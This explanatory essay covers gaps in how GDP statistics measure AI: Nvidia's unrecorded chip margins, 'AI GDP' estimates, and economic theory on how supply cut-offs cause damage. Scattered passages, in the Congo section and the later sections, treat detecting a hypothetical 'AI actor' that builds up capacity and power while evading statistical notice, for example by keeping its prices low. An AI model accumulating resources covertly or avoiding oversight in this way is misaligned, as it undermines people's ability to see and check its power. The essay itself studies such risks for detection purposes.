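American companies now invest roughly $400 billion a year in computing equipment, almost three times as much as in 2023, yet this has added little to measured GDP growth. The usual explanation is that they import much of the equipment, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete because some of the value in those imports is American, and nobody recorded it as an export when it left the country.

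Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays foreign contractors, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells the chips to foreign server makers, which sell servers containing them to American data-centre owners such as Microsoft. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 per chip and charges the server maker $40,000. The server maker then charges the data-centre owner $50,000 for the chip as part of a server. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, and the foreign companies have added $20,000 between them.

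| Dollars per chip | What US statisticians record | With Nvidia's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data-centre owner | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Exports | 0 | +30,000 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| US GDP | 0 | 30,000 |

Subtracting the full $50,000 as an import would be correct if the $30,000 had first counted as an export. It did not, so the chip adds nothing to US GDP. The $30,000 would also be missing if the server went to a data centre in France, because US statisticians would record no investment, import or export.

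GDP includes Nvidia's spending on chip design as investment in research, but not what that investment later earns.

Epoch AI finds that the gap arises only when four conditions hold. An American company without factories of its own must:

- have its product made abroad
- sell it abroad
- sell it in a different condition from the one in which it bought it
- receive no explicit payment for its intellectual property

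Apple usually fails to meet one of these conditions. An iPhone sold in the United States is recorded as an import at the price Apple paid its contractor, and Apple's markup is added at home, where it counts toward US GDP. When Apple sells a phone abroad, a foreign subsidiary usually makes the sale and pays the American company for its technology. That payment counts as an export of intellectual property, at a price Apple sets.

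Other American chip designers meet all four conditions, but Nvidia is so much larger that including the top five would barely change the total. Epoch AI had an AI agent check the 414 industries in the US accounts for the same problem. The agent attributed a gap of $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else. Epoch AI only spot-checked these answers and warns against relying on the $4 billion figure.

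### Could the value be recorded somewhere else?

Epoch AI checked every category where the missing $30,000 might plausibly be, because its absence from one category would not matter if it appeared in another.

Data on goods exports typically miss Nvidia's chip sales, because the data come from customs records and the chips are already overseas when Nvidia sells them. US exports of computers rose from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to over $150 billion in 2026, but mostly because of goods passing through the country. Companies import chips and components from Asia, send them to countries such as Mexico for assembly, and import them again as servers. Over roughly the same period, computer imports rose from about $150 billion a year to nearly $600 billion.

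Nvidia's chip designs leave the United States, but they are unlikely to show up as exports of intellectual property, because Nvidia pays TSMC to make the chips and TSMC does not pay for the designs. Recorded exports of intellectual property did rise by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65% of the increase came from tax havens such as Ireland and Switzerland, whereas most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. The increase is also too small to account for Nvidia's US profits, which were around $120 billion before tax in the year to January 2026.

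Nvidia's foreign sales do not count as exports of computer services because the company sells chips. Exports of computer services also show no jump around 2024.

That leaves merchanting, in which a company buys goods abroad and resells them abroad without bringing them home. The rules require the company to resell the goods in the same condition. Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and has contractors assemble, package and test them before it sells them, so its chips do not qualify. The whole US category comes to less than $1 billion a year.

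Epoch AI shared its analysis with the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts. The BEA replied that goods are harder to track when they change owners than when they cross a border. It added that information on what contractors buy abroad, and on sales from the contractor's country to a third country, is "not collected on US customs documentation" and is not available elsewhere. This reply strongly supports the existence of the gap, but the size of the gap is Epoch AI's own estimate.

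### How large is the gap?

Nobody collects data on the missing sales, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's operating income as a substitute. Operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business. Epoch AI took the worldwide figure, removed one-off charges for unsold H20 chips, and multiplied the result by the share of profit that Nvidia books in the United States.

This substitute could be too high if Nvidia imports some chips itself at cost, because the import price then excludes its margin on those chips and that margin is not missing from GDP. It could also be too low, because operating income leaves out some American value added. If Nvidia spent $2,000 of its $30,000 on American staff who coordinate the contractors, operating income would be only $28,000. The estimate also depends on where Nvidia books its profits, which may not be where the work was done, as in Ireland's figures.

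On this basis, US growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the official figures. Official growth is too low because the gap has widened so fast as a share of GDP. A gap that stayed at the same share would make the economy look smaller without affecting its growth rate. In a $30 trillion economy, an error of 0.3 points means the gap grew by about $90 billion in a year. If Nvidia's income kept growing exponentially at its current rate, the error would reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028, but few companies sustain such growth for long.

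An error of 0.3 percentage points is easy to overlook because ordinary revisions can be larger. Official growth for the second quarter stood at 1.5% when Epoch AI published its report in August 2026. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.2%, a revision more than twice the size of the error. But revisions can go in either direction, while this error lowers official growth for as long as Nvidia grows faster than the economy.

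Goldman Sachs had reported a somewhat smaller shortfall a year earlier, about 0.2 points of growth a year. Its economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to American GDP since 2022, of which official figures captured only $45 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*. They attributed the gap to statisticians treating chips as inputs, which count only when someone buys a final product. This does not explain a lasting gap well, because the final product's price includes the chip's value. Goldman's calculation also left out foreign sales of equipment produced abroad, which seems to exclude the sales that Epoch AI found missing, so neither estimate confirms the other.

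### The income total, and the world total

Comparing total income with total spending did not reveal the gap in the first quarter of 2026. The two totals should be equal, and the income total does include Nvidia's contribution, since the company reports its American wages, profits and taxes. If Nvidia were the only problem, the income total would have been higher than GDP. Larger errors in the opposite direction, partly from people underreporting their income to the tax authorities, made it 0.9% lower. An AI actor that appeared in only one total could escape notice in the same way.

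The missing value does not appear in Taiwan's GDP either. Taiwan's statisticians record goods according to who owns them, so they count what Nvidia pays TSMC and treat Nvidia's sale to the server maker as a deal between two foreign companies. Epoch AI considers this correct, and without it Taiwan's economy would look far larger than it is. But no country counts the $30,000, so world GDP rises by only $20,000 when the data-centre owner pays $50,000 for the server.

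Profit shifting leaves the world total unchanged, but this output is missing from that total too, only because two statistical offices follow different rules. Taiwan could help fill the gap by publishing these sales by company or industry, but it does not.

### The 2025 rules on companies without factories

The International Monetary Fund's *Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Manual* sets out the rules for recording trade and other international transactions. Its seventh edition (BPM7) came out in 2025 alongside the new System of National Accounts. Both use the term "factoryless goods producer" for a company that designs and sells goods which contractors make for it.

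A decision tree in the UN Statistics Division's draft chapter separates factoryless producers from similar cases. If a company owns most of the materials and keeps ownership while a contractor works on them, it is paying for processing. If it instead controls production and supplies significant intellectual property without charging for it, it is a factoryless producer. If it does neither, it is a trader, and its sales count as merchanting unless the goods enter its own country. Nvidia supplies its designs without charge, which keeps its contribution out of the figures for intellectual property and is also part of what makes it a factoryless producer under the new rules.

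Under BPM7, statisticians should treat the chip as though it had passed through the United States. It would count as a $10,000 import from Taiwan and a $40,000 export to the server maker's country, which would add the missing $30,000 to GDP.

The previous edition of the manual already suggested that factoryless production is not merchanting, as the BEA acknowledged in 2014, but its wording was less clear. British statisticians also had trouble with it, and the UK Statistics Authority (2025) had to correct an earlier paper for its advisers that said the old manual classed factoryless production as merchanting.

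The US debate over how to classify factoryless producers predates the AI boom. The Economic Classification Policy Committee, which advises on how to classify American businesses by industry, recommended counting these producers as manufacturers from 2012. But PMPA's *Factoryless Goods Producer (FGP) Fact Sheet* (2021), from a trade association of machine shops, describes US agencies as still differing in how they treat such companies.

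Opponents told the White House budget office that counting goods made overseas as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing at home. The objection has some force, because if Nvidia's chips counted as American manufactured exports, a politician could point to booming exports even if no new American factory had opened. The BEA, which also lacked the data, announced that it had no plans to change its main accounts. Its June 2026 manual still does not count such sales as exports.

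Epoch AI suggests treating Nvidia's markup as an export of intellectual property to the country that makes the chips. This would also add $30,000 to GDP, without counting Taiwanese production as American. But it would break with the international standard and require statisticians to record a payment that no one made. Either change could take years, since the BEA took five years to adopt the last revision of the System of National Accounts. It appears that no method has changed since Epoch AI's report.

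### The same company in Israel's accounts

Israel's economic data already count chips made abroad for Nvidia. Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 and kept its operations as a separate accounting unit. As a result, much of the revenue from the unit's products is attributed to Israel, although TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Ynet's *Nvidia’s gifts are distorting Israel’s economic data* adds that the unit's management and intellectual property are registered in Israel.

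Calcalist's *Nvidia accounts for 90% of Israel's production abroad* (2026) reports that production outside the country rose from 1.3% of Israeli GDP in early 2023 to 5.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Without this production, Israel's economy would have grown by 2.1% in 2025 instead of 3.5%, according to Globes' *Israel's GDP growth reflects fast-rising Nvidia revenue* (2026).

The Israeli statistics bureau now publishes GDP both with and without production abroad. Calcalist attributes over 90% of that production to Nvidia based on its own reporting, but the official breakdown by company is secret. The economist Benjamin Bental told Globes that it makes sense to count a return on Israeli knowledge, but that the extra output doesn't mean Israeli workers have become more productive.

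For someone looking for a powerful company, the Israeli approach is clearly better than the American one because it records the output and shows on a separate line how quickly it is growing. But like Ireland's jump in 2015, Nvidia stands out partly because the country is small. In the United States, the same line would include many more companies, so it would be harder to guess which one was responsible for a rise.

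### How trade records exposed forced labour in the Congo

From 1885, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State, about a million square miles, as his own possession. His decrees of the early 1890s made its rubber and ivory the property of the state, so the people who gathered them could no longer sell them freely. Missionaries reported killings and severed hands. The Congo government denied the reports, and in 1897 the British government declined to act.

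E. D. Morel worked at the time for Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line, where he ran the department that dealt with the Congo. He decided to check the territory's trade figures. European merchants in West Africa mostly paid for local produce with goods such as cloth, salt and tools. Over several years, a colony's imports should therefore have been worth at least as much as its exports. They should really have been worth more, because officials, soldiers and railways also needed supplies from Europe. This was the pattern in British and French colonies nearby, but not in the Congo. In *King Leopold's Rule in Africa* (1904), Morel gave figures for 1899 to 1902:

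| | Pounds sterling |
|---|---|
| Exports, mostly rubber | 7,360,130 |
| Imports | 3,529,317 |
| Imports for the administration and to pay soldiers and hired workers | 2,636,000 |
| Imports left to pay for the exports | 893,317 |

The remaining imports were worth about 12% of the exports. The people who gathered the rubber were getting almost nothing for it, so Morel inferred that someone was forcing them to work. The cargo lists supported this inference. Elder Dempster's ships were bringing home more rubber and ivory than the Congo government reported, and on the way out they carried thousands of rifles and large quantities of ammunition.

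A trade surplus alone would not have proved forced labour. Ireland's surplus doubled in 2015 because companies had moved their patents there. Morel's inference was sound because he could rule out other explanations. The gatherers had no patents to license, and any proper payment from merchants would have had to arrive by ship. The decrees explained why merchants were not paying, and missionaries had described how officials made people work. In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled through the upper Congo to investigate, and his report confirmed the abuses.

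Morel also had unusually good access. According to The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold’s Congo*, a subsidiary of his employer had a monopoly on all cargo to and from the territory. One company's records therefore covered all the trade, and Morel could compare them with what the government published. An outside investigator of an AI actor would have to combine the records of many shipping lines, and the customs declarations that cover them all are usually confidential.

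The type of goods matters even more. Rubber is heavy and has to leave through a port, but a design or a trained model does not. Robots also need no wages, so an investigator could not ask, as Morel did, where the workers' pay was. An AI actor building up its own capacity would probably produce the opposite trade pattern, with chips, transformers and ore arriving year after year and few products leaving. To see that pattern, a customs office would have to know which importers belonged to the actor, and the pattern would fade as the actor learned to make those goods itself.

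## Why can AI output multiply while its share of GDP barely moves?

A sector's share of GDP depends on what buyers pay for its output, so if prices fall as fast as output grows, the share stays the same. This can happen even when an AI company sells only to domestic buyers and reports every sale. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality improvements, grew more than twentyfold in 2025. Yet by their figures, the whole sector is less than 1% of GDP.

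### Price times quantity

Suppose households spend 1,000 a year, including 10 on AI services. The next year, the price of AI services falls by 90% and households use ten times as much. The AI developer buys nothing from other companies.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of AI service sold | 10 | 100 |
| Price per unit | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Spending on AI | 10 | 10 |
| Spending on everything else | 990 | 990 |
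| AI's share of GDP | 1% | 1% |

AI's share would rise only if the quantity grew by a larger factor than the price fell, for instance if households used twenty times as much.

Real GDP, which removes price changes, should include the extra output. How much that output adds depends on which year's prices statisticians use. At the first year's prices, GDP rises from 1,000 to 1,090, or by 9%. At the second year's prices, the first year's AI services would have been worth only 1, so GDP rises from 991 to 1,000, or by 0.9%. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two, which is 4.9% here.

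To record GDP growth of 4.9%, statisticians have to know that the price of AI fell by 90%. This is difficult when models keep improving, because a better model at the same price counts as a cheaper one. If they estimated a fall of only 30%, they would record 43% more AI output instead of 900% more, and GDP growth of 0.4% instead of 4.9%. Better quality adjustment would correct the growth rate but leave AI's share of GDP at 1%, because the share is based on what people actually spent.

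Computer chips have followed this pattern for decades. Each generation cost far less for the same performance, so output grew enormously while the semiconductor industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. Korinek and McKelvey add that official price indices understated how fast chip prices were falling, even though everyone in the industry knew chips were improving quickly.

### When businesses buy the AI

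The households in the example were final buyers. When a business buys AI services to use up in production, the services are an intermediate input, and statisticians subtract their cost from the business's output to calculate its value added.

Suppose a law firm charges its clients 100 and buys nothing from other companies. It then replaces staff who cost 40 with AI services that cost 10. Competition may or may not force it to pass the saving of 30 on to clients.

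| | Before AI | With AI, same fees | With AI, lower fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Law firm buys AI services | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Law firm's value added | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| AI developer's value added | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total value added | 100 | 100 | 70 |

The AI does work that used to cost 40, but the developer's value added is only 10. If fees stay the same, GDP does not change, and the law firm keeps the other 30 as profit. If fees fall, legal services contribute less to GDP at current prices, although clients get the same work and can spend the 30 they save on something else.

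Adjusting for quality does not help much either. If statisticians decide that this year's AI is ten times as good as last year's, they raise the developer's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount. Real GDP changes only if clients get more or better legal work, or if the developer sells its services abroad.

Nobody knows how much AI output goes to businesses as an input. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, assume that final buyers still take a large share of it, because few companies outside the AI industry rely on AI yet. They count research computing, a form of investment, as a final purchase. But Korinek and McKelvey write that most AI production counts as an intermediate good. Both concede that the data are poor.

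Coyle and Poquiz report that statistical offices do not currently ask firms which AI services they buy. Existing surveys mostly record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends, and they group AI purchases with other software. Some AI is also added to products that firms already had, such as office software. Even complete records of purchases could miss the main change. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved into factories.

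### Measuring AI output from electricity

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the value of AI computing from electricity use, without sales records. They start with projections of how much electricity American AI data centres use. From roughly how much power each type of chip draws and how common each type is, they work out how many hours the chips run. They then multiply those hours by the price of renting such a chip. If chips that each draw one kilowatt use 1,000 kilowatt-hours, they run for 1,000 hours in total, and at a rental price of $2 an hour the computing is worth $2,000.

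This method has an advantage for detecting an AI actor because it counts all computing at the rental price, including computing that a company does for itself, whereas official statistics value unsold output at cost or leave it out. It also counts free services, and Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures suggesting that only about 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users were subscribers.

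The harder step is converting computing into output. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. They group models by benchmark score and track the lowest price in each group. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and the price per token at a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year. But answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending grew 2.4-fold, so inference output grew about 39-fold.

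The estimate for training is based on research showing that developers need about 65% less computing each year to train a model of the same quality. Combined with a threefold annual increase in computing, this implies that training output grows about ninefold a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, billion dollars | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Computing, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
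| Growth of inference output | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Growth of training output | | 782% | 788% |
| Growth of total AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

As a check, they separately estimated spending from chip sales. In that estimate, which covers the whole world rather than the United States, spending grew even faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey also propose measuring "AI GDP". They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports answers from its models. Training a model counts as investment in the island's own capital. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of what it imports.

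| Billion dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 45 | 110 |
| Revenue from AI services | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| Electricity | −2 | −6 | −12 |
| Human labour | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |

AI GDP in 2025 was similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. At current prices, it grew about 145% a year, so AI's share of the economy rose from under 0.2% to about 0.8%. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew about 2,600% a year.

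Unlike ordinary GDP, AI GDP excludes wages. Korinek and McKelvey treat wages as payments to the human economy and subtract them, which makes AI GDP closer to the AI sector's profits before depreciation. For an actor with almost no employees, AI GDP and ordinary value added would be nearly the same.

Chips do not add to the total because the island imports them, so the investment and the import cancel out. The total therefore excludes Nvidia's profits. If an AI actor made its own chips in factories run by AI models, the island would have to include those factories.

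### How solid are the estimates?

Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on how companies divide their computing between training and inference, so they assumed an even split. That assumption is probably wrong, since spending at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that inference takes less than half, but correcting it would not change the results much. If inference had taken a third of American AI computing in 2025, the same calculation would give output growth of about 1,800% instead of 2,271%, and AI GDP of $236 billion instead of $251 billion.

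Profit margins matter more. The revenue estimate assumes that developers charge 50% more than their inference computing costs. If they charged only enough to cover those costs, AI GDP would be $196 billion, and if they charged twice those costs, it would be $306 billion.

The growth figures also depend on margins staying constant. Korinek and McKelvey measure spending from computing costs but adjust it using the prices customers pay. Suppose prices fell 16-fold but the cost of producing an answer fell only tenfold, because competition forced developers to accept lower profits. Inference output would then have grown 24-fold rather than 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins are positive but modest, and acknowledge they cannot rule out a decline.

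The index's weakest assumption is that benchmark scores track economic value. If a model reaches last year's score at a sixteenth of the price, the index counts each dollar spent on it as buying 16 times as much. But a law firm does not become 16 times as productive if its lawyers still have to check every answer. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and note that people also use powerful models for tasks that a simpler one could do. OpenRouter's prices may also be atypical. US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) chose not to publish a series of token prices in their research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, partly because posted prices may differ from what large customers pay under contract.

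The paper's quality-adjusted figure for AI GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the entire American economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. Much of the extra output exists because AI became so cheap that people used it for things they would not have paid for before. The quality-adjusted figures are reasonable evidence that productive capacity is growing much faster than sales, but they cannot replace AI's share of GDP as a measure of its size in the economy.

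### The last time GDP seemed to miss something

Economists have had a similar argument about the internet. Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after about 2004, while people gained free search engines, maps and video. Some economists suspected that productivity was still growing quickly and that statistics were missing it. David Byrne and others in 2016, and Chad Syverson in 2017, concluded that the statistics did miss some output but far too little to explain the slowdown. If unmeasured digital output were the explanation, the slowdown should also have been worse in countries that relied more on digital technology, and it was not.

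Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and do not claim that AI is distorting headline GDP much today. As an upper bound, they estimate that real growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains they measure had passed into final products.

They reply that AI could differ from earlier digital technology, which helped people do things and so was limited in value by how much time and attention people had. A better search engine is worth little to someone who has no time to read the results. AI could replace the people, which would remove that limit. The main question is therefore whether AI will do whole jobs or keep depending on people to direct and check it. The history of the internet is good evidence about a technology that depends on people, but weak evidence about a factory that runs without any.

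AI's share of GDP could also rise suddenly. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can replace workers widely, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model, and the price may stop falling. The law firm pays 10 for AI that replaced 40 in wages. If the developer had no rivals, it could charge almost 40, and its value added would nearly quadruple for the same work. AI's share is low today partly because developers compete. A dominant actor that wanted to avoid notice could keep its prices low.

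### What Federal Reserve economists find

So far, American statistics mostly show the building and equipping of data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes a surge in this investment but small effects on productivity. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the paper's projection that data-centre investment will exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or more than 2% of GDP. About half of the spending goes on imports.

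Imports make a large difference to every estimate of AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted technology imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data-centre construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock-market boom that came with it. These estimates use official trade data, so they leave out most of the value Nvidia adds to chips made abroad.

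National accounts have no line for AI, so Soto and colleagues made their own estimate by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers. Each part includes things unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Companies' reported capital spending has the same problem. Amazon, consistently the largest spender, also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

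Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers now make up a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Their share of the industry's value added may be smaller, since many developers pay much of their revenue to cloud companies for computing.

Evidence on productivity is mixed. Soto and colleagues found no clear change in the productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI. But *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Both findings can be true because the information sector is only one of the three industries that Soto and colleagues classed as highly exposed.

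Official prices have recently moved in the opposite direction from Korinek and McKelvey's index. 金融界 reports that a consumer price category that includes software, computers and video equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. More expensive data storage explains part of the rise. Carollo and colleagues think software companies may also be charging for new AI features.

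When companies add such features, measured inflation and output depend heavily on quality adjustment. Suppose a software subscription goes from 100 to 108 because the company has added an AI assistant. If statisticians treat it as the same product, they record 8% inflation and no extra output. If they judge that the assistant is worth 8 to customers, they record 8% more output and no inflation. The rise in the price category suggests that official statistics for the products consumers buy are not recording anything like the estimated 94% fall. It does not refute that estimate, because the category covers much more than AI.

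### An account for the whole sector

A satellite account would gather AI activity from many industries into one set of tables without changing headline GDP. The United States has already produced one for the digital economy. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) urges statistical offices to start building satellite accounts for AI now.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has started work on a similar set of tables. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes the plan, which follows the principles of the national accounts. The ONS has chosen several categories of AI-related products, but the work does not yet have the status of official statistics. The office still has to define AI and decide which country should record an asset when its owner and users are in different places.

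The ONS plan stays within national accounts, so its results should be comparable with the rest of GDP, but it will share their difficulties with unsold output and internal prices. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate from electricity avoids some of those difficulties but requires much stronger assumptions about what the computing is worth.

Another option is to count companies instead of products. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found more than 5,800 AI companies, with combined revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion. Researchers first had to decide which companies belonged to the sector, which brought them closer to identifying an AI actor. But the totals do not show whether thousands of companies share the revenue or a few receive nearly all of it.

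In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the revenue of AI start-ups. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts their share at about 89% among the companies that the news site The Information tracks, up 4.5 percentage points in six months. That group excludes giants such as Google, and revenue depends on how each company books its sales through partners. Still, the figure shows a concentration that a total for the sector could not, and it comes from journalists who collected data company by company.

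AI GDP is even less suited to identifying an actor, because it treats the whole sector as a single economy and ignores who owns what within it. If one owner had bought every AI company in the United States at the start of 2025 and changed nothing else, AI GDP for that year would still have been $251 billion.

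## Does a small share of GDP mean little power?

A supplier with a small share of GDP can still have a lot of power. An industry's sales show roughly what the economy would lose if its output fell slightly. But a supplier that can cut customers off almost completely can do far more damage, especially if those customers have no good substitute. So even perfect figures for AI's share of the American economy, now less than 1%, would not show how much harm an AI actor could do by withholding its services.

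### What an industry's sales do measure

In 1978 the American economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about how trouble in one industry affects the whole economy:

change in GDP (%) ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the industry's productivity (%)

American electricity producers have sales equal to roughly 3% of GDP. If they became 1% less productive, GDP would fall by about 0.03%. David Baqaee explains in an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021) that this holds regardless of how complicated the supply chains are or how easily customers could switch to something else, as long as the economy is perfectly competitive and the change is small.

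The theorem works because businesses in a competitive market keep buying electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs. The price therefore measures what they would lose if the last unit disappeared. That unit might light an empty car park, while others keep hospitals and water pumps running. All units sell at the same price, so total sales greatly understate the loss if all the electricity disappeared.

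The theorem uses sales rather than value added, which makes it hard to apply when companies make their inputs in-house. In the earlier example of three companies, Y sold computing for 100, and total value added was 180. If those companies were the whole economy, a 1% fall in the productivity of computing would reduce GDP by about 0.56%. After the merger, the same fall would reduce GDP by just as much, but nobody buys computing from the data centre, so an outsider can no longer calculate the effect.

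Competition is also a strong assumption. It requires companies to charge what one more unit costs to make, but Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip that its contractors make for $10,000. When prices are well above cost, the effect of a shock also depends on which companies grow and which shrink afterwards, and sales figures do not show this.

### Losing 90% of an input

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the damage from a large shock depends on how easily buyers can replace what they have lost. The American supermarket chain Walmart has about the same sales as the entire American electricity industry, so the two are equally important by Hulten's theorem. But losing electricity would do more damage, because Walmart's customers could go to other shops, while almost nobody could work for long without electricity.

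The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 1, buyers respond to a 1% rise in an input's relative price by using 1% less of it relative to other inputs, so its share of their spending stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 0.5% less, so its share rises.

Suppose an input takes 5% of spending and every other input stays available in its usual quantity. Let x be the supply of the input as a fraction of its normal level, and s the elasticity. A standard formula for output, with normal output set to 1, is:

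output = (0.05 × x^((s − 1) ÷ s) + 0.95)^(s ÷ (s − 1))

Now let supply fall by 90%, so that x is 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, (s − 1) ÷ s is −1, and the calculation is:

- 0.1 to the power of −1 is 10
- 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 = 1.45
- output = 1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.69

Output falls by 31%. When the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to x^0.05. Since 0.1^0.05 is 0.89, output falls by about 11%. Hulten's theorem gives the same 11% if one measures the changes in logarithms, as economists usually do, but it gives that answer for every elasticity.

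| Elasticity | Output lost if supply falls 1% | Output lost if supply falls 50% | Output lost if supply falls 90% | Input's share of spending after the 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.4% | 10.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 13% | 79% | 99.8% |

When supply falls by 1%, the elasticity hardly matters and Hulten's theorem is very accurate. When supply falls by 90%, the loss ranges from 7% to 79% depending on the elasticity, although the input accounted for 5% of spending beforehand in every case.

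The last column illustrates the main idea of Baqaee and Farhi's proof. If an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its price so much that its share of spending jumps. The change in that share determines how far Hulten's theorem is off, at least for shocks of moderate size. A reasonable correction is to use the average of the shares before and after the shock. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the supply raises the input's share from 5% to 9.5%. The loss is 3.4% under Hulten's theorem, 4.9% with the correction, and 4.8% under the exact formula.

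Baqaee and Farhi applied a correction of this kind to the oil crises of the 1970s, when oil's share of world output rose steeply. The correction almost tripled the estimated damage to the world economy. They also found, in a model of American industries, that a large fall in oil and gas production did more harm than a similar fall in retail trade, which is a larger industry.

These results are good evidence that shares of GDP are a poor guide to the effects of large disruptions, but the correction can't serve as a warning because the share jumps only after someone has cut the supply. Until then, an essential input and an easily replaced one can look identical in the accounts.

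### When an input is small because it is plentiful

An input can also take a small share of spending because it is abundant. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, if supply grows tenfold, the price drops so far that the input's share of spending falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If a sole supplier then cut deliveries by 99%, output would fall by 34%.

The falling price of AI services could have this effect if businesses came to depend on them. Many businesses could probably manage without AI for now, because the people who used to do the work are still available. Managing without it would be harder if nobody trained for those jobs for ten years. The elasticity would then have fallen, possibly along with AI's share of GDP.

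Conversely, whatever remains scarce can take up a larger share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi find that industries with slow productivity growth took up a growing share of the American economy between 1948 and 2014, because the rest of the economy needed their output, which did not get cheaper as quickly as other goods and services. If AI made most things cheap, GDP might come to consist largely of the few things AI could not make.

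Losses can be larger still in the first weeks after a disruption. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which companies cannot change their prices immediately. When a shock hits, some lose money and default, which can make the damage much larger than Hulten's theorem implies. Prices adjust in the medium run, but the theorem holds again only in the long run, when profits in every industry are back to zero. The paper cites supply disruptions during the pandemic and recent wars, which cost far more than the affected industries' shares of GDP, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

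### Germany's trading partners

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways that trade makes a country powerful. Trade brings in goods that the country can use, for instance to prepare for war. It also gives trading partners a reason to do what the country wants, because they would suffer if the trade stopped. These correspond closely to command over resources and the ability to impose losses, the two parts of economic power.

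Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which had become the largest customer of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Suppose a small country has exports worth 100 and sells 50 of that to a large country whose imports total 5,000. If the trade stops, the small country loses half its exports and the large one loses 1% of its imports. The trade has the same monetary value for both, but losing it would hurt the small country far more. Neither the trade balance nor the large country's GDP would show this.

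To measure such dependence, Hirschman devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is among its partners, an ancestor of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. It is based on the sum of the squares of the partners' shares. That sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44 for a country that sells 60% of its exports to one partner and 20% to each of two others, and 0.10 for a country that divides its exports equally among ten partners.

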